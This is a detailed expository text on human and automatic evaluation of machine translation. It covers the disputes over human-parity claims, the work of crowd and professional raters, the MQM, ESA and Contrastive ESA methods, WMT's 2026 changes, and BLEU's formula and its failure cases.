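The test set had 2,001 Chinese sentences, but half of them were originally English. WMT had paid translators to turn English news into Chinese so that it could test both translation directions with the same material. For these sentences, Microsoft's system was translating text back into its original language.

Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original text, and researchers call its unusual features *translationese*. Toral and colleagues found that the variety of words was 13% higher in the half of the test set originally written in Chinese than in the translated half. They expected the translated half to be easier for a machine to translate.

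Graham and colleagues split Microsoft's published ratings by original language:

| Original language | Sentences | Human translation, raw | Combo-6, raw | Human translation, standardised | Combo-6, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 0.252 | 0.434 |

Combo-6 scored 9.5 points higher on text originally in English than on text originally in Chinese, while the human translation scored 2.9 points higher. The overall tie therefore combined a lead for the human translation on the Chinese half with a lead for Combo-6 on the English half. Toral and colleagues analysed the same ratings with a statistical model that allowed for sentence length and differences between raters, and found that the human translation was significantly better on text originally in Chinese.

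This objection concerns the test set and partly supports the raters' judgment. Microsoft's crowd workers did prefer the human translation when the text was suitable, although 92 sentences are too few to be conclusive.

Translationese has much less effect on comparisons between machines. At WMT in 2017 and 2018, almost every system got higher DA scores on the half of the test set whose source text was already a translation. The average gain ranged from 1.65 points for Russian to English to 18.04 for English to Latvian. But the correlation between systems' scores on the two halves was usually above 0.9, and the lowest was 0.703, for Turkish to English in 2018.

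### Professional translators and whole documents

Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three researchers in language processing rank three translations of each sentence. The sentences appeared in their original order, with neighbouring sentences visible. Scores were calculated from the rankings using the method WMT adopted in 2014. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored well above Microsoft's system among the translators, 2.247 to 1.197. It also scored higher among the researchers, 1.324 to 0.940, but that difference was not significant. The translators agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a κ of 0.254 compared with 0.130.

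Toral and colleagues concluded that people without translation training overlook subtle errors. They cite an earlier study covering 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did. Overlooking subtle errors would affect a ranking if machines make more of them, though higher marks alone would not.

This is weak evidence against crowd ratings, since none of the five raters was a crowd worker. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of native language. The translations were in English, and one of the translators was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers.

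The 2018 experiment by Läubli and colleagues suggests that hiring professionals is not enough. They asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and the human one, using only text originally in Chinese. Some choices were between single sentences and others between whole news articles. Translators who judged adequacy saw the source, and those who judged fluency saw only the English. They preferred:

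| Question and unit | Machine translation | Tie | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Like Microsoft's crowd workers, the professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the adequacy of single sentences (p = 0.244), but they significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents.

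Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In an article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem correct in an isolated sentence, but a reader of the article would think there were three apps. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" becomes the "Python Cultural Festival" one sentence later.

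The adequacy result is therefore good evidence that sentence-by-sentence ratings leave out part of translation quality, whoever does the rating. The fluency result is less favourable to the crowd, because professionals could detect a difference in fluency even in single sentences. Raters in adequacy DA do not score fluency, so their ratings may miss this difference.

Graham and colleagues criticised both replies for going back to relative ranking and for using a few judges who seldom agreed. In the study by Läubli and colleagues, agreement between judges (κ) ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. The 200 document judgements of adequacy also covered far fewer than 200 documents, and the single-sentence result for adequacy came from only two translators.

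### Crowd workers with context

Graham and colleagues tested whether giving crowd workers context would help. They repeated the evaluation on Mechanical Turk, using only text originally in Chinese and showing the sentences of each document in order. The 131 workers supplied 13,214 ratings, of which 6,606 came from workers who passed the reliability checks. Those workers rated the human translation significantly higher than Combo-6.

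This is the best evidence in the dispute that crowd workers can distinguish a professional translation from a good machine translation. They reached the same conclusion as the professionals in both 2018 replies, for much less money. Läubli and colleagues paid their translators an average of US$188.75 to judge 55 documents and 120 sentences, or about 33 cents per source sentence. An adequacy rating in the original DA study cost less than one cent.

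It is less clear how much the context helped. The human translation led by 3.8 raw points, compared with 2.8 in Microsoft's ratings of isolated sentences originally in Chinese. These figures come from different workers and sentences, so the increase could be due to chance. The larger number of sentences and the choice of text could explain most of the change from a tie to a significant difference.

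Graham and colleagues point out that the result applies only to this system and test set. It refutes one claim of parity but does not show that parity is impossible for machines.

### Parity claims at WMT 2019

WMT's 2019 evaluation led to further claims that machines had equalled or surpassed human translators. By then, WMT had stopped using test text that was itself a translation, and raters saw each document's sentences in order, but only one at a time. Crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the ratings and researchers supplied the rest. Slightly under half of the crowd workers' ratings passed quality control.

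In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral had 14 people compare the best machine system's translations with human translations of about 300 sentences per language pair. Some were translators, and the others knew both languages well. All could consult the whole source document.

For English to German, WMT had found the machine significantly better than the human translator. In the new evaluation, neither translators nor non-translators had a significant preference, which is consistent with parity but doesn't support the machine's superiority. For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation, contrary to the claim of parity. The split was 42.3% to 34.4% among translators and 45.5% to 35.8% among non-translators.

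The German-to-English result depended on who was asked and which human translation they saw. WMT had used one human translation as the reference and entered a second one alongside the machines. These are the percentages of sentences for which each person preferred the first and the second translation named:

| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or reference | 40–39 | 46–42 | 59–22 |
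| Machine or second human translation | 34–46 | 35–57 | 66–19 |
| Reference or second human translation | 35–49 | 37–56 | 40–30 |

The translators liked the second human translation best, but the non-translator liked it least. It shared the least wording with the other two translations, so it was probably the freest. Raters at WMT had compared it with the reference, and Toral thinks they penalised it for differing from that reference. This is the reference bias that Ma and colleagues looked for and hardly ever found, but they did not compare a professional's free translation with a machine's literal one.

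The difference between translators and non-translators in this table depends on one non-translator. For English to Russian, the two groups agreed. In defence of untrained raters, Toral also asks whether a difference that only professionals notice should count against a machine, since most people who use machine translation are not translators. But some errors, such as a changed medicine dose, can harm readers who don't notice them.

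### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Freitag and colleagues adapted *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a framework for classifying translation errors, so that raters would identify errors instead of forming an overall impression. An annotator reads the source and the translation in the context of the whole document, highlights each error, and assigns it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (local conventions, such as the format of names).

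A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a small imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste. A segment's score is a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punctuation}}$$

Here $n_{\text{major}}$ is the number of major errors, $n_{\text{punctuation}}$ the number of minor punctuation errors, and $n_{\text{minor}}$ the number of other minor errors. A lower score is better, and neutral errors add nothing to it. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25.

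Suppose a translation says engineers "cleaned" a bridge's cables where the source says they checked them. It also contains an awkward phrase and a misplaced comma that doesn't affect the meaning. The penalty is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, and most of it comes from one wrong word that a DA worker might not notice.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated systems well and gave stable rankings. These are practical reasons, not evidence that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one.

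### How expert and crowd rankings differed

"Experts, Errors, and Context" applied Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation, covering 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, including human ones. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of them annotated each segment.

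They also collected ratings on a simpler scale from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 ("perfect"), once from crowd workers and once from a separate group of professionals. Both groups saw the source text and the whole document. These are the ranks for Chinese to English:

| Translation | WMT's crowd (DA) | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
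| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat_AI | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent_Translation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

WMT's crowd ranked Human-B below all eight machine systems, while both groups of professionals ranked it above all of them. Human-B's average MQM penalty was 3.62 per segment, compared with 5.03 for VolcTrans, the best machine system. Freitag and colleagues found that WMT and MQM scores were negatively correlated for this language pair.

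The human translation accounts for the negative correlation. Among the eight machine systems alone, WMT's crowd ratings and the MQM ratings give the same order for 18 of the 28 pairs, which is a weak positive relationship. WMT's scores for these systems were also very close, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. Chance does not easily explain Human-B's score, which was 0.131 below VolcTrans's, a gap of nearly four standard errors with about 1,700 ratings each. If the professionals are right, the crowd workers shared an error that averaging their ratings cannot remove.

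The English-to-German results are much better for the crowd. This table gives the share of pairs that each group put in the same order as MQM, based on the published rankings:

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's official ratings | 64% | 50% |
| Crowd, 0–6 scale | 91% | 60% |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 98% | 98% |

For English to German, WMT's official raters were researchers and translators, so their poor result is not evidence against crowd workers. The crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale gave ratings much closer to the professionals' and ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second. This may be because they rated every segment, while WMT collected fewer than one rating for every two segments.

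Linguists produced a third human translation into German, Human-P, by rephrasing an existing translation as much as they could. Professional translators ranked it above every machine system in both of their evaluations. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, and WMT's researchers and translators ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues attribute its low rank to crowd workers' preference for literal translations, but on these figures WMT's researchers and translators had an even stronger preference for them.

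For Chinese to English, WMT's evaluation differed from MQM in three ways. Its raters were crowd workers, they compared translations with a reference instead of the source, and they gave overall ratings instead of marking errors. The two sets of ratings on the 0–6 scale allow a fairer comparison of crowd workers with professionals, because they differ mainly in who did the rating. The professionals rated each segment three times and the crowd only once, which favours the professionals, but the crowd's agreement with MQM was still only 60% for this language pair.

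The crowd's average scores for English to German also fell in a narrower range, from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. When scores are this close together, a small preference shared by the raters can change the ranking.

Six MQM annotators can share a bias just as crowd workers can, and as professional translators they may prefer the kind of translation that professionals produce. The two groups of professionals used different methods and still agreed on nearly every pair, so the result does not depend on the details of MQM or on who was in each group, though the whole profession could still share a bias. But the MQM annotators had to mark specific errors, which other people can check, and major errors accounted for most of the gap between the human and machine translations. In English to German, the machine systems received more than four times as many penalty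 points for mistranslations as the two ordinary human translations did.

MQM also requires trained people to rate many segments. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely reproducing their full ranking would take 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

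## Rating methods that followed Direct Assessment

After 2021, WMT kept DA's scale from 0 to 100 but changed most of the rest of the procedure. Raters now compare the translation with the source text and mark errors before giving a rating, and most raters are professionals. In 2026, WMT also dropped the rule that raters see only one translation at a time.

| Method | What the rater sees | What the rater records | Usual raters |
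|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based DA | One translation and a reference | A rating from 0 to 100 | Crowd workers and researchers |
| DA+SQM (2022) | One translation and the source | A rating from 0 to 100, on a scale with written descriptions | Bilingual researchers and professionals |
| ESA (2024) | One translation and the source | Errors and their severity, then a rating from 0 to 100 | Professionals, with a paid crowd for some languages |
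| Contrastive ESA (2026) | Several translations and the source | Errors and their severity, then a rating in steps of five | Professional translators in the published trial |
| MQM | One translation and the source | Errors, their category and their severity, from which a formula gives the score | Trained professionals |

### The end of rating without the source

Ul Haq and colleagues say 2022 was the last year WMT had people rate translations without seeing the source. Mechanical Turk workers did these ratings for translations into English. Since then WMT has mostly used professional translators, who see the source when they rate.

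In 2021, Freitag and colleagues complained that evaluators often had inexperienced people rate isolated sentences because it was convenient. They compared crowd workers with professional raters, hoping to encourage more careful evaluation, particularly in shared tasks like WMT's. The crowd ranked a professional's Chinese-to-English translation below every machine's, which probably influenced WMT's switch to professional raters.

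In 2025 WMT still used paid crowd workers to judge translations into some languages, including Egyptian Arabic, Maasai and Serbian. These workers had to know both the source and target languages, but most of the crowd workers who had made DA cheap did not know both.

Rating translations against the source removes any bias towards the reference's wording and any effect of the reference's mistakes. It also lets WMT evaluate translations that have no reference. Of the 16 language pairs that *In the Blind* covers from the 2026 evaluation, ten had no human reference, so reference-based DA would have needed a machine translation as the reference.

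### Descriptions on the slider

WMT introduced DA+SQM in 2022 for translation from English and between languages other than English. It combines Direct Assessment with the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), a scale from 0 to 6 that Freitag and colleagues had tried in 2021. The rater still moves a slider and the software records a number out of 100, but the slider has seven marks and written descriptions of quality levels, from almost no meaning preserved to perfect meaning and grammar.

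Graham and colleagues deliberately left out descriptions of the score levels because their wording can distort the ratings. The argument for restoring them is that without them each rater has to decide what a 60 means. Standardising the ratings afterwards corrects for some of the resulting differences between raters, but it became less reliable once WMT began showing raters whole documents.

### Error Span Annotation

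In ESA, the annotator reads the source and the translation and highlights each error. A *minor* error is one of style, grammar or word choice. A *major* error changes the meaning significantly or makes the text hard to understand. For omissions, the annotator highlights a "missing" tag. The annotator then rates the whole segment on a slider, where 0 means nonsense, 33 substantial problems, 66 small problems and 100 a perfect translation.

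In the bridge example, a DA worker who reads quickly might miss the wrong word "cleaned" and give the translation 90. An ESA annotator looks for errors before rating, so they are more likely to notice the word, mark it as a major error and give the translation perhaps 60.

In ESA, the marked errors don't determine the rating, so two annotators who mark the same errors can still disagree about how bad they are, whereas in MQM their scores would always be the same. This lets an ESA annotator treat a wrong medicine dose as worse than a wrong street name, although both are major errors. In WMT's 2025 data, *In the Blind* found that paragraphs with more marked errors tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.69.

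*Error Span Annotation*, the 2024 paper that introduced the method (ESA), compared it with MQM and DA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. It found that ESA was faster and cheaper than MQM at similar quality, and that annotators did not need MQM training. WMT adopted ESA the same year, with professional annotators (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, WMT used ESA for all but two language pairs.

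ESA still takes much longer than DA. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) had ten bilingual speakers annotate 540 translations with two programs. The speakers averaged 145 seconds per translation with the older program and 124 with the newer one. An adequacy rating in the original DA study took 25.5 seconds, but that was for a single sentence. The texts in the 2026 study came from WMT 2025, where segments were often whole paragraphs.

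Asking annotators to mark errors also does not guarantee that they find them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotations with those from its own method, RATE. WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the RATE annotators marked, while the RATE annotators had marked 90% of WMT's. Another set of ESA annotations covered 52% of the RATE errors, so much of the gap probably comes from WMT's annotators or their working conditions rather than from ESA itself. An annotator who highlighted every word would cover every error, so these figures do not show how many of the RATE annotators' extra marks were real errors.

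### Several translations on one screen

Under ESA's guidelines, annotators had to give better translations higher scores than worse ones. That is hard when they see each translation alone and can't go back to change a rating. In Contrastive ESA, the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks the errors in each, rates each segment of each translation separately, and can return to earlier screens to change ratings.

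The scale also changed to steps of five, with ranges described by how much work a translation would need before someone could use it. A rating of 85–100 means little or no proofreading, 45–60 means substantial revision, and 0–20 means translating the text again.

Side-by-side annotation should help for two reasons. The annotator saves time by reading the source only once for several translations, and after finding an error in one translation, knows what to check in the others.

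Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025. The 97 segments came from 38 documents, which included news, videos and social media posts. Professional translators annotated the output of nine systems and one human translation, plus two duplicates to check whether annotators repeated their own ratings. The translators saw one, two, three or four translations at a time, and a different set of annotators then repeated the whole evaluation.

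| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Disagreement between annotators (points) | Annotators' disagreement with themselves (points) | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same translation. Stability measures how well a random part of the data reproduces the ranking from all of it, using Kendall's τ. If $C$ pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then without ties

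$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which cut the time per segment by 31% and disagreement between annotators by 15%. With the same budget, an evaluator could collect about 45% more ratings, which would reduce the standard error of a system's score by about 17% if the ratings were equally good.

The saving in time is the more convincing result, although it was uneven. When annotators saw several translations side by side, time per segment fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news and from 100.3 to 71.3 for videos, but stayed at about 55 for social media posts. Part of the saving came from marking fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. The drop in marked errors counts somewhat against the idea that side-by-side reading reveals errors annotators would otherwise miss, though some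 of the extra marks they made when seeing one translation at a time may have been mistaken.

The evidence of better ratings is weaker. Disagreement between annotators was 19.0 with two translations, 17.0 with three and 19.0 with four, so the lower figure for three may be partly due to chance. Annotators' disagreement with themselves did not improve. Scores were also closer together, with the gap between the best and worst systems' averages shrinking from 22.4 points to 18.7. That is about the same proportion as the fall in disagreement, and when all ratings lie closer together, annotators will differ by fewer points even if they are no better at telling translations apart. Stability, which is what matters for ranking systems, barely changed. A τ of 0.802 means about 90.1% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.813 means about 90.7%.

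The baseline in this comparison is contrastive ESA with a single translation on screen, rather than ordinary ESA or DA. A smaller trial, with four translations and different annotators, compared the new guidelines with the old ones while showing one translation at a time. Disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but the time per segment rose from 151 seconds to 167. The trial changed the guidelines, the tutorial and the scale together, so it can't show whether the written descriptions helped. It suggests that better instructions can improve agreement about as much as putting translations side by side.

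### Does a translation have to be rated alone?

Graham and colleagues designed DA on the premise that neighbouring translations sway the rater. Zouhar and colleagues measured this effect by comparing ratings of the same translation when it appeared on screen beside stronger and weaker neighbours. A stronger neighbour lowered the rating by about half a point out of 100 on average. With three translations on screen, the drop was 0.6 points when they measured the neighbours by the best one and 1.4 points when they used the neighbours' average. Neighbours with similar wording changed the rating by only about 0.2 points, and position on the screen made almost no difference.

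Contrast between translations on the same screen shifts ratings in the expected direction, but the effect is small. Two annotators rating the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points, and they disagreed more when they rated translations in isolation. Contrast also does little harm to the ranking if translations are grouped on screens at random. Good systems then mostly appear beside worse ones and bad systems beside better ones, which slightly widens the gaps between them but doesn't reverse their order.

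The order was the same for 41 of the 45 pairs of systems whether annotators saw one translation on screen or three. The human translation changed most, rising from fifth to third when three were shown, and its distance from the best system shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9. Annotators may appreciate a human translator's freer wording more when they can see the alternatives, but 97 segments are too few to be confident about this rise.

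Showing several translations at once might not have worked as well for DA. The annotators in the Japanese experiment were professionals who searched for errors and worked from written descriptions of what each score meant. A crowd worker who gives a quick overall impression has less guidance, and may be more influenced by the other translations shown. DA's reliability test would also suffer, because a worker could spot a damaged copy next to its original without reading anything else.

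### The 2026 evaluation

WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of its biggest changes for the year. Annotators were to see each translation in the context of its document, and to judge translations of speech against the original video instead of a transcript. Some source texts came with instructions, such as to use a formal style or particular terms, and failing to follow these instructions counted as an error.

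WMT also planned to have people evaluate nearly every submitted system, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones beforehand. To make this feasible, it relied on *dynamic sampling*. The task description for another WMT competition (2026) explains that this method samples weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation goes on. Pearmut, the annotation software that WMT used, offers one such rule. It usually picks from the systems with the best scores so far, but with a small probability it picks any system at random. The best systems therefore get the most ratings and the most precise scores.

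Dynamic sampling weakens the argument that contrast effects cancel out. As weak systems drop out, strong systems increasingly appear on screen together, which should lower their later ratings a little compared with those of systems rated mostly alongside weaker ones. Half a point is small, but *In the Blind* found the six strongest participating systems only about three points apart on a large set of segments. The Japanese experiment did not test this because it used a fixed set of systems in random combinations.

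*In the Blind* reanalysed the published annotations, which contain 561,481 marked errors, about half of them major. For the 44 systems in its 16 language pairs, it calculated the ranking in two ways, once by averaging over all segments and once by averaging within each document first. These are the results for three of the entries:

| Translation | Rank, averaging over segments | Rank, averaging within documents first |
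|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Machine translation corrected by people | 8 | 2 |
| PseudoRef, chosen automatically from several machines' output | 13 | 20 |

Human translation came first either way, which is notable after years of claims that machines had caught up. However, the overall ranking is not a fair comparison, because the human translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs and annotators rated different systems on different selections of text. On the same 1,363 segments, human translation from scratch scored 83.7 and PseudoRef scored 78.0.

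The other two entries moved so much because documents differ in length. Annotators saw each spoken document as one segment, while a software document could have 37. Spoken material made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents among PseudoRef's annotated texts, and PseudoRef did worst on it. One way of averaging weights all segments equally and the other weights all documents equally. Neither is wrong, but the choice moved corrected machine translation by six places.

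Scores from 2026 are also hard to compare with earlier ones. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic system for finding translations that contain errors, reports that its developers could not know in advance whether the new ratings would match those from earlier ESA evaluations. They had to choose a threshold that would still work if the ratings shifted. Both methods use a scale from 0 to 100, but they describe the scores differently, so a 60 under one may not mean the same as a 60 under the other.

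### Where people still use plain DA

Plain DA is still used. Pearmut includes it alongside ESA and MQM for evaluators who want a quick overall rating and don't need to know what went wrong. Ul Haq and colleagues used reference-based DA with crowd workers in their 2025 comparison of text and audio.

For many researchers, the practical alternative to DA is to do no human evaluation. Zouhar and Kocmi checked 82 papers on translation models from 2025 conferences and found that 55 reported none. DA's rating is still used as the last step of ESA, and developers still train automatic metrics on the DA ratings that WMT collected.

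## What BLEU computes and which translations it misjudges

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) has long been the most common automatic metric of translation quality. Papineni and three colleagues published it in 2002 because asking people to judge translations was too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system. It relies on the tendency of good translations to share more wording with a reference translation than bad ones do. This tendency has many exceptions, most of which follow directly from BLEU's formula.

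### The formula

BLEU compares *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates a *precision*, the share of the n-grams in the translations that also appear in the references:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{g} \min\big(t_s(g),\, h_s(g)\big)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{g} t_s(g)}$$

Here $s$ runs over the segments of the test set, and $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams in the translation of each segment. $t_s(g)$ is the number of times $g$ appears in the translation, and $h_s(g)$ is the number of times it appears in the human reference. Taking the smaller of the two counts, which is called *clipping*, stops a system from raising its score by repeating a common word. If the translation is "the the the the" and the reference contains "the" twice, only two of the four words count, and $p_1$ is 2/4.

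A system could still get a high precision by translating only the parts it was sure of. BLEU therefore applies a *brevity penalty* (BP), which depends on the total length of the translations, $c$, and of the references, $r$:

$$\mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

BLEU uses a brevity penalty rather than the more obvious remedy of measuring *recall*, the share of the reference that appears in the translation. BLEU allows several references per segment, and Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) explain in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that recall is hard to define with more than one. They call the brevity penalty a stop-gap.

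The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the penalty:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The BLEU score is a number from 0 to 1, which researchers usually multiply by 100. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Most programs can avoid this by *smoothing*, which replaces a count of zero with a small positive number.

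### Two translations of one sentence

Suppose the reference is "the committee did not approve the new budget on Monday", and two systems translate the same source sentence:

- System 1: "The committee did approve the new budget on Monday"
- System 2: "On Monday the panel declined to approve the new spending plan"

System 1 has reversed the meaning, while System 2 has expressed it correctly in different words. Ignoring capital letters, BLEU gives these results:

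| | System 1 (wrong) | System 2 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared with the reference | 9/9 | 6/11 |
| Two-word runs | 7/8 | 3/10 |
| Three-word runs | 5/7 | 1/9 |
| Four-word runs | 3/6 | 0/8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.895 | 1 |
| BLEU | 66.9 | 0 |

System 1's score is

$$0.895 \times \left(\frac{9}{9} \times \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{7} \times \frac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.669$$

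BLEU penalizes System 1 only for the n-grams that span the missing "not", such as "did approve", and for being one word short. System 2 scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. A common form of smoothing counts half a match instead of none, which would raise System 2's score to 18.4, still far below System 1's.

A careful DA worker would put the two translations in the opposite order, rating System 1's sentence close to the bottom of the scale and System 2's high, perhaps with a few points off because "panel" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "committee".

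A hurried worker might overlook the missing "not" and give System 1's sentence 95. But other workers would notice the error and lower the average, whereas the BLEU score is 67 every time.

Real systems make this kind of mistake. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues studied how WMT's 2018 and 2019 systems translated negation in *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020). One Turkish sentence warned people not to run for public office if they can't take criticism from voters. The best Turkish-to-English system translated this as a statement that such people were candidates. In a Lithuanian news story, a family's lawyer wanted a not-guilty verdict overturned, but in the English translation the lawyer asked for a conviction to be lifted.

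DA ratings reflected some of these errors. The best Lithuanian-to-English system had an average standardised rating of 0.262 on sentences without negation and 0.093 on sentences with it. However, the best Finnish-to-English and Kazakh-to-English systems scored higher on sentences with negation.

### Synonyms, wrong words and word order

Small changes to the reference show what BLEU rewards:

| Translation | Meaning | BLEU |
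|---|---|---|
| The committee did not approve the new budget on Tuesday | Wrong day | 88.0 |
| On Monday the committee did not approve the new budget | Correct | 83.1 |
| The new budget on Monday did not approve the committee | Nonsense | 69.9 |
| The committee did not pass the new budget on Monday | Correct | 65.8 |
| The committee did not reject the new budget on Monday | Opposite | 65.8 |
| New budget on Monday | Fragment | 22.3 |

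"Pass" and "reject" get the same score because BLEU only counts matches with the reference, and neither word is in it. Replacing a word in the middle of a sentence breaks one single-word match, two two-word matches, three three-word matches and four four-word matches, which leaves precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. The last word of a sentence belongs to only one run of each length, so getting the day wrong lowers the score much less than using a harmless synonym for "approve".

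BLEU also gives every word the same weight, so leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out an article in the same position. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) calculated which words contributed to the scores of six sign language translation systems. Function words, such as articles and prepositions, accounted for 37% of the total.

They also measured how well BLEU separates meaning from wording in ordinary text. BLEU varied by 7.7 points among different human wordings of the same sentence, and the average gap between these and translations of unrelated sentences was only 16.5 points. They then tested BLEU on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings. Pairs with the same meaning scored higher than pairs with different meanings 61% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The dataset's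 designers chose pairs that would defeat word matching, so BLEU should do better on ordinary translations.

A third dataset, made up of pairs of film subtitles that people had rated for similarity of meaning, was not built to be misleading in this way. The average BLEU score rose only from 9 for the least similar quarter of the pairs to 14 for the most similar quarter. Ranum and colleagues proposed a rival metric, in which a language model answers questions about the translation, and its scores rose from 9 to 72.

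BLEU checks word order only within runs of up to four words, and gives no credit for putting the runs in the right order. Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how much reordering this allows, using a real machine translation from Arabic that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and then leaves out a verb before "to Miami, Florida". The sentence has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 of its 17 two-word runs match one of the four references. Splitting it at the seven runs that don't match gives eight blocks. The longest are "to the American plane" and "to Miami, Florida." with its punctuation, and the shortest are single words such as "when" and "taken".

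No matching run can cross from one block into the next, because a longer run matches only if every two-word run inside it matches. The eight blocks can therefore appear in any order without losing a match. If a translation has $k$ words and $b$ matching two-word runs, the number of orders is

$$(k - b)! = (18 - 10)! = 8! = 40{,}320$$

One of these versions begins "which will he was , when taken" and scores no lower than the original. Some sentences in the same evaluation had more than $10^{73}$ possible orders. Words that match nothing in the reference translations can also be replaced without lowering the score, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters".

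This count alone is weak evidence of how BLEU performs in practice, because systems don't shuffle their output at random. The number of orders also falls quickly as translations get closer to the reference. System 1's mistranslation has 9 words and 7 matching pairs, which allows only 2! = 2 orders. System 2's correct translation has 11 words and 3 matching pairs, which allows 8! = 40,320. BLEU therefore constrains word order least when a translation is worded differently from the reference, even if the translation is good.

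### Systems that BLEU ranked wrongly

Callison-Burch and colleagues also gave two cases in which BLEU and human judges disagreed about real systems. The first came from an evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation that NIST, the US standards agency, ran in 2005. Of the seven entries they compared, the one that judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

A sentence about Kharazi, an Iranian minister boycotting a conference, shows the difference. The winning entry used "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where it had "meddling". Two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott altogether, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. Yet the two translations had similar numbers of matches. The better one matched 24 single words and 12 four-word runs, and the worse one matched 27 and 10.

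The winning entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped to produce it, choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them for high BLEU scores. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy scores among those six ($R^2 = 0.87$), but only 14% when the edited entry was included. With only seven entries, one outlier can change this figure a great deal, but the outlier here was the best translation.

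For the second case, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one on the full French and English proceedings of the European Parliament, about 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on 1/64 of that, choosing the amount so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system. They rated Systran above the weaker statistical system, although Systran had the lower BLEU score.

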